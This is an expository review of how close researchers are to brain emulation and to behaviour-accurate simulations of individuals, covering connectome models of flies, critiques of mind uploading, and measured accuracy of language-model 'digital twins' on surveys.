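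Schons makes the same point about small brains. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a roundworm has, yet there is still no good emulation of the worm. Even one model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters, and nobody has the recordings to set them correctly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli's group, therefore concludes that the main barrier "is not hardware or algorithms" but a lack of good experimental data. Hardware still matters, since moving data between processors would slow any simulation of a mammal's brain, but a faster computer would still have to use guessed parameter values.

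Data on wiring are arriving quickly. Software now traces the neurons, but people have to check its work, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Google Research's PATHFINDER cuts that checking about 80-fold. Other researchers swell the tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, or give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins to make it easier for software to follow. The cost per mapped neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Researchers can also preserve dead tissue, so with enough money and microscopes they could map a large brain over many years.

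Brain activity has to be recorded in living brains, and the limits on this are partly physical. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light doesn't reach deep into a large brain. No one has yet recorded every firing of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Schons estimates that recording capacity has grown a thousandfold in forty years. Sampling a whole human brain 200 times a second would need a further increase of several hundred thousandfold, which would take more than half a century even at the same pace. So a human emulation within a few decades would have to be built without a complete recording.

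Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the relation between structure and activity in small animals and applying it to large ones. In a worm, a fish or a fly, researchers can hope to measure both in the same individual. If they could learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, they could map a human brain after death and infer its activity without ever having recorded it. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has begun collecting such data. They recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Schons calls the inference from structure to activity speculative and surprisingly little explored. The case for a human emulation within decades depends more on that inference than on any advance in mapping.

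### A fly's feeding reflex from its wiring

One encouraging result shows that researchers can sometimes learn a lot from a brain's wiring with hardly any recordings of its activity. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the map of a fruit fly's central brain into a program of 127,400 point neurons. When one neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the strength of the mapped connections. The voltage leaks away over time, and a neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. The researchers used each neuron's likely chemical messenger to infer whether it excites or inhibits others. They took nearly all the remaining numbers from earlier work on flies and adjusted only one, the effect of a single synapse.

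When researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. The same neuron fires when a living fly tastes sugar. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the same mix of strong and weak connections, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the behaviour came from the fly's particular wiring.

For a harder test, they used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region would lift the tube when stimulated. They then tested each type in flies bred so that light would activate it. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the tube, and 10 did. Of the 95 it ruled out, four also lifted it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But because only 14 types lifted the tube, answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, so it is more informative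 that the model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm.

Its errors also show what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until excited, so a neuron that works by switching off an inhibitor has nothing to switch off. The model also omits neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that at least one of the missed types seems to depend on. A model with these gaps can still predict a reflex that runs from tongue to muscle in a few steps, but probably not a choice that depends on hunger and past experience.

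The wiring diagram came from one fly, and the tests used others. The method works because flies are wired much alike, so it predicts how flies typically behave. Schons notes that flies have idiosyncratic "personalities", and a simulation of a particular fly would also have to reproduce those.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video in which a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Philip Shiu, first author of the fly study, is Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

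Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the company's method. Its engineers joined Shiu's brain model to a published model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body. The program turns that activity into simple commands such as "forward", "left" or "groom". Separate controllers then move the legs, and the loop starts again.

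The brain model chooses among a few behaviours but doesn't carry them out. The engineers adapted walking controllers trained to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly some neurons should affect the body. The visual activity shown in the video has little effect on what the fly does, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative". The company also writes that nobody should yet take the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

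*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published within weeks, argues that a short script could replace the connectome without changing the video much. The script would tell the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Eon's model also lacks the about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's equivalent of a spinal cord that turn commands into leg movements.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded by connecting a simulated roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and training the combination to walk. It walked, although a worm has no legs and its neurons can't contain instructions for moving them, because the training had supplied those instructions. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia campus told The Transmitter that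 a random network connected to the body in Eon's way might walk too, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its connectome did any better. Shiu partly agreed. He said the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The earlier study of feeding is better evidence than the video because it included a shuffled network for comparison, and that network failed. Eon closed the loop between a connectome model and a moving body, a necessary step for any emulation meant to behave like its original. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

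### What "a few decades" means

Schons finds it plausible that people who read the essay today will live to see a human brain run on a computer, probably some decades from now. Schons writes that if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

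Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. That would move the emulation to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s, so "a few decades" is the optimistic end of the range.

For the early date to hold, the small-brain project has to get the roughly $100 million it needs and succeed. Software has to take over nearly all the checking of maps, which many experts expect soon. Mapping also has to get much cheaper, since Schons extrapolates from current equipment prices that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion. Researchers also have to find a way to infer activity from structure. All of this would take longer if they discovered that a neuron's behaviour depends on hundreds of different molecules, which Schons considers possible.

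Faster progress in AI might bring the date forward, but Schons doubts it would do so by much. Fixing, cutting and imaging tissue takes as long as the chemistry and physics require, and the steps have to happen in order. This argument is reasonable for the laboratory work, but it applies less to inferring activity from structure, where a better learning algorithm might extract more from the same data.

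The Allen Institute gives much less detail. Its article says that scientists now regard human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if". It says the job would take something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money, and that researchers would also have to infer what some neurons do. The article gives no probability or range for the date. Its estimate is not independent, because it announces the report by Zanichelli's group, quotes Schons as the project's leader, and draws on Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who co-wrote the report. Two prominent sources agree on "a few decades" largely because they rely on the same work.

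Schons calls the transfer of a whole identity "another step up the speculation ladder", because researchers will almost certainly have to fill the gaps in each brain's data with data from other brains, which would make the first emulations generic. Researchers could still use a generic human emulation to learn which details matter, and could then try to adjust it to one person's wiring, much as Wang's group adapted its shared core to a new mouse.

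But they adapted the core to living mice, whereas structural emulation needs a detailed wiring map that can only be made from a dead brain. An emulation built from such a map would start from the person's state at death, and nobody could then ask the person the same questions to see whether the answers matched. Checking the copy would require recording the person's behaviour before death and keeping part of that record out of the model.

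## The case that it is far off or cannot be dated

Most people who reject an early date are arguing about uploading, which means moving a whole mind onto a computer, usually by emulating the brain. Uploading is harder than simulating how a person behaves, so some of their arguments don't apply to a behaviour-accurate simulation. They also disagree about whether uploading will take a very long time or never succeed.

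### Copying neurons without understanding them

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, argues that a brain copied neuron by neuron will fail if its builders don't know what the parts are for. Such a copy would be an enormous list of the properties of each numbered neuron and its synapses with others. He compares it with a program that looks like ordinary machine-learning software, with algorithms a programmer can read and variables with names such as "value function". In that program, only the numbers that store a person's memories, beliefs and desires are unreadable, and these come from a scan of her brain.

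Both projects start with a human connectome, and Byrnes wants researchers to make one. He objects to the first project's next step, in which researchers measure and model how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, connect the models according to the connectome, and expect the result to behave like the person.

The economist Robin Hanson defends that step in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the signals should be well insulated from the many other physical events in a cell. He also argues that the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so good models of the cells add up to a good model of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also saw little need to understand the whole system, but said that researchers need some understanding of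 function to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

One of Byrnes's examples is the release of breast milk. When a baby suckles, a group of neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fires together every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Researchers knew exactly what they had to explain and could reach these neurons unusually easily, but the explanation still took about twenty years. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions connect the cells, so nobody could see how they fired together. In a 2008 computer model by the neuroscientist Gareth Leng's group, the cells release oxytocin and a second chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals then spread through the surrounding tissue.

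A wiring map doesn't show this kind of signal. Engineers who followed the map would get neurons that fire out of step, and they would have no particular reason to suspect the dendrites. Someone who knew what the cells do could instead write a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has a similar gap because it leaves out neuropeptides, the class of chemicals that includes oxytocin.

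Another example is the timing of food aversions. People often come to loathe a food they ate a few hours before feeling sick. According to Byrnes, the aversion doesn't form if the nausea comes within minutes or days later. He cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that seems to explain why. A new taste starts two molecular processes in certain neurons of the cortex, after a delay of 15 to 30 minutes. One wears off after about three hours and the other after eight.

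The response of such a neuron may depend on what the animal ate that morning. Researchers who measure it for ten seconds at a time, and assume that only the last few seconds matter, will mistake that effect for noise. Byrnes concedes that nobody would much mind an upload without taste aversions. But he suspects that ordinary thinking also depends on slow processes, since an idea seems to come back more easily if you considered it three hours ago than if you last considered it yesterday. A simulation without these processes could match every neuron over ten seconds and still be inaccurate over a day.

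In both examples, mistakes are hard to find. Byrnes writes that until the simulation behaves like the original, "you just have a bad model and no clue how to fix it". Even when it comes close, its builders can't tell whether a remaining error matters unless they know what the faulty part contributes.

The best reply is that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a commenter from a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" agrees that copying all the low-level detail would be far too complex and expensive, and proposes not copying it. Researchers would cover a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, and train a network to move a virtual mouse as the real one moves. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. A network trained this way on nursing mothers could learn when the milk comes without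 representing any hormones. The interview simulations already predict survey answers without any neuroscience.

This seems right about prediction in general, but the mouse enclosure is only a proposal, and the commenter claims only that training can recover "some subset" of the original structure. To learn an eight-hour dependence, the network would also need data with enough meals followed by illness hours later. That is easy to arrange for mice, but a person might have food poisoning a handful of times in her life, so the network would have to learn the pattern mostly from other people.

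*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) credits Eon Systems' virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy" from little more than the wiring and a simple model neuron. However, separate trained controllers moved the fly's legs, so the result doesn't count as heavily against Byrnes as it would if the wiring and model neuron had been enough for the whole animal's behaviour.

Byrnes's argument therefore applies mainly to structural emulation. It hardly affects language models or neural emulators that learn from coarse brain recordings. He does not claim that uploading is impossible, and he offers no date for it. He calls himself "more optimistic" about uploading with reverse engineering. In the discussion, he is "pretty pessimistic" about uploads arriving before other kinds of human-level AI but declines to call it hopeless.

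### How far off neuroscientists think it is

The reverse engineering that Byrnes recommends could take a very long time. Dobromir Rahnev, a neuroscientist who studies perception, agrees in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025) that knowing how the brain computes would be a shortcut. He compares it to building a car by knowing how cars work, instead of scanning one and blindly copying every part. But he thinks researchers are extremely far from that knowledge, whereas Byrnes thinks it is fairly tractable to work out what parts of the brain are for.

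Rahnev fully expects mind uploading to happen one day. He would be "shocked" if it worked within 100 years, but thinks it might in 200. These dates are unusually definite, but he gives no calculation for either. He also has in mind a conscious mind living in a simulated world with convincing senses, so his estimate is of little use for predicting when a program will be able to answer someone's e-mails as that person would.

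*Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* presents the views of six researchers from the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT. According to its introduction, hundreds of scientists, with AI tools and volunteer proofreaders around the world, needed six years to map a fly's brain, and researchers estimate that a mouse's will take another 10 to 15. Counted from 2026, the mouse map alone would be ready between 2036 and 2041. Schons's optimistic schedule has a convincing mouse emulation running in the 2030s, so these estimates would leave little or no time to turn the map into a working model.

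Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, thinks a map would not be enough, and notes that researchers have failed to emulate the roundworm, whose nervous system is fully mapped. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole worm's activity while it behaves. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI agents for mapping brains, says that nobody has even a list of all the circuits in the human brain. He adds that researchers disagree about what would count as "good enough", with some satisfied by recordings of activity and others insisting on biophysical detail. Without that agreement, it is hard to say how much work remains, and so hard to justify any date.

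Ila Fiete, a professor at the institute, is more hopeful and thinks transferring consciousness "could be possible". She points to early studies that infer what individual neurons do by combining a connectome with existing knowledge of the circuit. She says the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. This is the same problem that Byrnes raises.

None of the six says it will never happen. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could transfer a consciousness with present knowledge, but adds "never say never!" The main difficulty he sees is explaining why we have experiences at all, a problem that a behaviour-accurate simulation doesn't need to solve. Caitlin Lienkaemper is sceptical partly because scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness. Only Catherine Liang clearly separates the two goals. She says we may one day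 be able to build models that imitate someone's memories, personality and behaviour well enough to serve as a "digital descendant", and treats whole-brain emulation as a further possibility that depends on what consciousness is.

### Minds as what living bodies do

Other critics think better measurements wouldn't help, because a mind can't be separated from a living body. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects uploading outright. Gizmodo's *You'll Probably Never Upload Your Mind Into a Computer* reports that he told a scientific meeting, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." His claim concerns reproducing a brain, but a program can sometimes predict a process that it can't reproduce exactly, as weather forecasts do for a few days.

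Johannes Jaeger makes the fullest argument of this kind in *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026. Flux published the same piece as *The myth of mind uploading*, subtitled "Minds are what bodies do". Jaeger puts the chance that uploading will ever happen and make people immortal at "basically zero". He doesn't base this on the technical hurdles, and says optimists may be right that engineers can overcome them.

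Jaeger argues against a thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. A surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. If no single swap changes anything important, the all-electronic brain at the end should still have the same mind. Jaeger compares this to replacing the planks of a ship. A carpenter can tell whether a new plank does the old one's job because that job is fixed, but what a neuron does depends on its neighbours, the chemicals around it and its own history. Nobody could list everything a neuron might do, or be sure that a device does all of it.

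Drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, Jaeger also argues that this is impossible in principle. A cell makes its own parts. Its proteins fold properly only if the acidity and salt levels inside the cell are right, and the cell keeps them right by using proteins that have already folded. Each process depends on the others, so Jaeger concludes that the rules come from inside the system and change as it runs. He therefore says it is "mistaking the map for the territory" to think that a program with fixed rules could represent every state the cell might reach.

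Much of this case concerns consciousness or identity rather than behaviour. Jaeger's claim that a copy in the cloud is "not you" is about identity. The philosopher Huaping Wang (2026) likewise argues that if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me". Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that consciousness is inseparable from life. Even if all of them are right, a program could still say and do what the person would.

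Jaeger's claim about open-endedness does bear on behaviour. But he reads Rosen as allowing that people can simulate a cell, and denying only that the simulation will "capture all the possible future dynamics". An incomplete simulation need not be wrong often. Jaeger compares the result to Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, but people can still do sums correctly. His argument includes no estimate of how often a person would do something that the simulation couldn't represent. It might not happen in an ordinary week. It is more likely over twenty years in which the person learns a trade and loses their faith, so the argument is strongest at the lifelong level.

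The body also affects behaviour in more ordinary ways. People answer differently when they are in pain or haven't slept. Rahnev points out that an upload would need simulated senses and signals such as hunger, thirst and heartbeat, and that even small distortions could harm it mentally. This is a reason to model the body, or at least to give the program information about the body's state. Doing so adds to the work but doesn't make it impossible.

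### Causes that leave no record

Even a perfect method could use only the information it has, and much of what shapes a person's behaviour leaves no usable trace. She may be dwelling on something she has told nobody, or irritable because of a hormone nobody measured. Other people's actions also change her plans.

The best evidence on this comes from an attempt to predict children's lives. A long-running American study had followed thousands of families since around 2000, and hundreds of researchers used its data to build predictive algorithms. One task was to predict each child's school grades at fifteen from 12,942 pieces of information about the child from birth to age nine. The best algorithm scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues then interviewed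 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023).

A boy called Charles in the study attended an online school and did well while he worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him. By the term when the study recorded his grades, he had moved to the basement and was playing video games. His grade average was 1.75 out of 4, but the prediction was 3.15. At age nine, a girl called Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most negative of four options. In fact, the two fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, but the prediction was 2.71. She told the interviewers that she had cried in school and the staff had no idea why.

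Lundberg and colleagues explain the failures by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people with identical records + error in learning the average for those people

Irreducible error is the part of the prediction error that no algorithm can remove without different data or a different task. The rest is learning error. Records of more children reduce only the learning error. More facts about each child reduce the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the number of possible combinations of facts grows much faster than any study can recruit children. Collecting more facts about each child therefore doesn't always improve predictions.

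This is strong evidence against forecasting someone's life years ahead, but simulating a person is a somewhat different task. A lifelong simulation receives later events as they happen, so its builders could tell it that Charles now works in the basement, and it would only have to predict what he does there. They couldn't do this for Hennessey, because the missing information was about her life at the time and no one had recorded it properly. Lundberg and colleagues also expect that very short horizons, such as one day, may be an exception to this unpredictability, so their evidence is weaker against everyday simulation than against lifelong simulation.

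Another reply is Brunet's standard, that a simulation need only match the spread of what the person might do. Sandberg and Bostrom had already used a version of it in their roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute. They thought the brain very probably contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two copies behave differently, so they asked only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise or chaos. If the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, nobody could distinguish the model's behaviour from something the person might have done.

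That answers the objection about chance, but not the one about missing facts. Suppose two girls have identical records, and each gets a frightening message from home during a lesson. One would walk out nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. A simulation that has only their records will give each a 50% chance of walking out, which is the right average for the pair but wrong for both girls. It has matched how much behaviour varies among people with that record, which is more than either girl's own behaviour varies. To do better, it needs a fact that distinguishes the two girls and is missing from their records.

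Researchers cannot easily know in advance whether they could obtain enough such facts. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information someone holds. They separate truly random error from error due to a poor model or to poor measurement of the causes or the outcome. Better research can reduce everything except the random error, and nobody can tell how large the random error is until the rest is gone. Lundberg and colleagues call some error "irreducible", but they mean irreducible for a given task and set of data, so they disagree with Yan and Rahal less than it appears.

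Yan and Rahal's argument gives reason to doubt both the claim that accurate prediction of a person will never come and any confident early date for it. They accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random and some data impossible to collect, so accuracy might stop improving well short of what a behaviour-accurate simulation needs. They also note that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Anyone who gives a date would therefore need to specify how far ahead the simulation must stay accurate.

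## How accurate present simulations of individuals are

Researchers have tested simulations of individuals, or digital twins, mostly on questionnaires. Published scores run from about 0.2 to above 0.9, and much of that spread comes from the choice of measure. A twin can come close to most of a person's answers while containing almost no information about how that person differs from other people.

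### What the scores measure

When people answer on a numerical scale, researchers often calculate

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range)

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's. The range is the distance between the ends of the scale. Twin-2K-500 uses this formula for its partial-credit scoring.

Four other measures are common. In these formulas, h is the human's answer and t is the twin's:

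- normalised accuracy = accuracy of the twins ÷ accuracy of people repeating their own answers
- correlation between people = correlation of h and t across all people, for one question
- profile correlation = correlation of h and t across all questions, for one person
- spread ratio = standard deviation of t ÷ standard deviation of h, for one question

A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 when they have no such relation. The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. A spread ratio below 1 means the twins' answers vary less than the people's.

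These measures can disagree completely. Suppose three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and a program gives the same answers for all of them:

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla | Program, for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I try to be honest | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Taxes are too high | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| I would share a false headline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The program is out by two-thirds of a point on average, so its accuracy is 0.89. If the three people would miss their own earlier answers by half a point, its normalised accuracy is 97%. Its profile correlations are 0.94 for Anna, 0.99 for Ben and 0.87 for Carla, because all three rate honesty high and false headlines low, as the program does. Yet it can't tell Anna from Carla. Only the spread ratio, which is zero, and the correlation between people reveal this. (That correlation is undefined when the program's answers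 never vary, and researchers may count it as zero.)

Suppose a second program answers the tax question with 5 for Anna, 6 for Ben and 7 for Carla. It has the order and the differences right, so its correlation between people and its spread ratio are both 1. But every answer is two points too high, so its accuracy is only 0.67. The second program would be more useful for finding out who most dislikes taxes, and the first for guessing what any of the three will say, but a behaviour-accurate simulation would have to do both.

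*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of whether models can infer personality from people's writing, also warns that low average error alone is not evidence of individualised behaviour.

### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Science Advances* in 2026, is the broadest public test of digital twins. Its 23 authors, nearly all at Columbia University, designed 19 studies in their own fields, on topics such as misinformation, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and online privacy. They registered 164 outcomes and their main measures in advance. Some of the studies repeated published experiments. Others were new, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data.

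Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel back, and 1,784 took part in an average of seven or eight studies each. Each person's twin, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions in the same experimental condition. The researchers ran versions of the twin with full personal data, with demographic data only and with no personal data. They also generated random answers without a model.

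The first and third columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two follow by arithmetic:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of the distance from random to perfect | Correlation between people | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 32.1% | 0.197 | 3.9% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 31.5% | 0.145 | 2.1% |
| None | 0.734 | 28.3% | 0.080 | 0.6% |
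| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0% | 0.001 | 0% |

Random answers score 0.629, which is 0.371 short of a perfect score. The full twins score 0.119 above random, which is about a third of that gap. The model with no personal data scores 0.105 above random, or 88% of the full twins' gain. Demographic facts account for most of the rest. The remaining difference of 0.002 between the full twins and the demographic ones is too small to distinguish from random variation.

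Personal data help more with the correlation between people, which rises from 0.080 to 0.197. The correlation is above zero even without personal data because people in different experimental conditions saw different questions, and the model's answers varied with the question. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a straight-line prediction from the twins' answers can explain. For a typical question with a correlation of 0.197, that share is about 4%. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

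Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the human answers, which no twin could predict, but noise can't account for most of it. If people's answers to a question correlated only 0.5 with their own answers two weeks later, a twin that reproduced their stable opinions perfectly could still reach a correlation of about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Noise alone would limit a perfect twin to 0.197 only if people's repeated answers correlated at about 0.04, which would make the question nearly meaningless.

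Results vary widely around the average. On one question, about how much people felt a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with full data, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. With the full data, the model was better at ranking people by how much they felt a lack of control, but its answers were still about as far from what each person said. Across the 164 outcomes, correlations tended to be higher on questions about reasoning and people's dealings with technology, and lower on questions about politics and those where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

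The twins were not especially accurate on averages either. Their average answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that a survey of about ten real people would estimate the human average roughly as well.

To find out whether the model or the personal data limited the twins' accuracy, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a form of the decision trees that Park's group used, on the same data. Even after training on 650 other participants' answers to a question, its correlation stayed below 0.29. So 500 answers of this kind seem to contain rather little information about how someone will respond in these particular studies, at least for a method that learns from a few hundred people. The twins matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, without being given anyone's answer to the question. That is an impressive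 saving of work for a researcher, but the twins still fall far short of predicting an individual's answers.

### Five distortions

The researchers found five patterns in the twins' errors. They call the most general one insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins were also closer on average to the model with no personal data than to their own humans, at distances of 0.175 and 0.252 with all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

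The twins' answers were also stereotyped. The full twins were even closer to the demographic twins, at an average distance of 0.132, although the full twins had hundreds more facts to use. In the study of hidden fees and surcharges, for example, liberal participants supported regulation more than conservative ones, but the twins exaggerated the liberals' support.

The twins represented some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In a separate test, Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in group averages when it used a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to replicate three national surveys from January, March and April 2026 (*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). It built one twin for each respondent, between about 3,400 and 6,700 per survey (*Methodology*,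 2026). These twins' results differed from the human results by an average of 12.4 percentage points per question. The error was 16.1 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, against 13.6 for Democrats and those who lean Democratic. It was 15.1 points for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults.

The Columbia twins showed ideological bias by viewing people and technology more favourably than the participants did. They were more likely to say that most people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy.

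The last distortion is that the twins were too rational and too knowledgeable. They answered factual questions about fees far better than the people they were meant to imitate. They also lacked ordinary human biases, except where the bias is famous. For example, people tend to keep whichever option someone has preselected for them. In a new scenario about green electricity, the participants did this but their twins did not. In a classic scenario about organ donation, the twins showed a strong effect of this kind and the participants showed none. The researchers think the model had learned the published result in training, which would explain why it predicted an effect that these participants did not show.

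It seems difficult for people who use twins to correct for such errors by judgement. The researchers showed 68 academics, managers and students the control-condition averages from five of the experiments and asked them to predict the treatment-condition averages, for both the humans and the twins. The respondents had a good sense of what people would do, but it misled them about the twins. The true effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the group's predictions in all five experiments for the humans, but outside it in three of the five for the twins.

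### Why the interview study reports higher scores

Park and colleagues' interview simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again, and their correlations on personality exceeded 0.8. These figures can be consistent with the other study's correlation of 0.197, because the two studies mostly measured different things.

According to Peng and colleagues, the interview study correlated answers across questions for each person, whereas the mega-study correlated them across people for each question. The difference matters because a program that gives identical answers for everyone, like the one that did so for Anna, Ben and Carla, can still score well by the first method. Most people describe themselves as more conscientious than neurotic, so a model can roughly predict which traits someone will rate higher without any information about her. This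 probably explains how Park's simulations reached 0.73 on personality from demographic facts alone.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap within a single set of twins. They used several language models to build twins from the Twin-2K-500 data and tested them on 17 tasks. The profile correlations were medium to large, but the correlations between people on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

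Park's 85% is also a normalised figure, whereas the mega-study's 0.748 is a raw score, so nobody should set the two side by side.

Familiar questions may have helped too. The General Social Survey and the experiments in the interview study are well known, and researchers have published decades of analysis of which opinions go together. A model can't have learned a particular participant's views from this, but it may have learned to infer her other views from one she mentioned. The mega-study has a clear example of how familiarity can do harm. An earlier, well-known experiment had found that first asking people to judge a headline's accuracy made them better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones. When Peng and colleagues repeated it with entertainment news and about 1,000 participants, the prompt widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.05 points on a six-point scale,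 which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the twins it widened the gap by 0.61, which someone testing them against the original publication would have counted as a success.

Finally, Peng's group objects that outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because Park's transcripts are private. This was a fair objection to the 2024 version, but the 2026 rerun left out the overlapping survey questions and, with a newer model, scored no lower. Direct overlap therefore probably explains little of the score.

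Even after these adjustments, the studies don't fully agree. In Park's rerun, the interview raised survey accuracy by nine points over demographic facts, while in the mega-study 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Scoring may explain part of the gap. Park's group counted only exact matches on the survey, while the Columbia group gave credit for near misses, which makes the methods look more alike. The kind of question probably matters more. The survey covers settled opinions on religion, politics and work, which people often mention when they tell their life story. Participants in the mega-study reacted to headlines, prices and product designs they had never seen. If so, present simulations are fairly good at filling in opinions close to what a person has already said, but poor at predicting how that person will respond to something new.

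### How much information twins hold about individuals

The correlation between people can itself be too generous in an experiment. If everyone in one group reads a more alarming story than everyone in the other, humans and twins will both give higher answers in that group, and this alone produces a correlation. Wang and colleagues, in their study of whether twins can replace some of the participants in an experiment, remove it by subtracting the average of each group:

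residual correlation = correlation of (h − average h in the same group) with (t − average t in the same group)

The remaining test is whether a twin predicts if its person will answer higher or lower than others who saw the same thing. Wang's group calculated this for 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using the GPT-4.1-mini twins its creators had released. The median was 0.028, and only two experiments exceeded 0.10.

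How well the twins reproduced an average effect was no guide to how well they predicted differences between individuals. One experiment tested framing, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among humans and 0.94 among twins, which looks like a good replication. But the residual correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave practically no information about which people were more swayed. The highest residual correlation, 0.260, came from a task on how people weigh proportions, but the twins' average effect in that task was in the wrong direction.

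The researchers then asked how many fewer human participants a study would need if it used such twins. Statistical methods can combine a few human answers with many predictions without letting the predictions bias the result. Even with unlimited predictions, these methods can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the square of the residual correlation, which for the best of the 12 tasks is 0.260², or 6.7%. Recruiting about 7% more people would give the same benefit.

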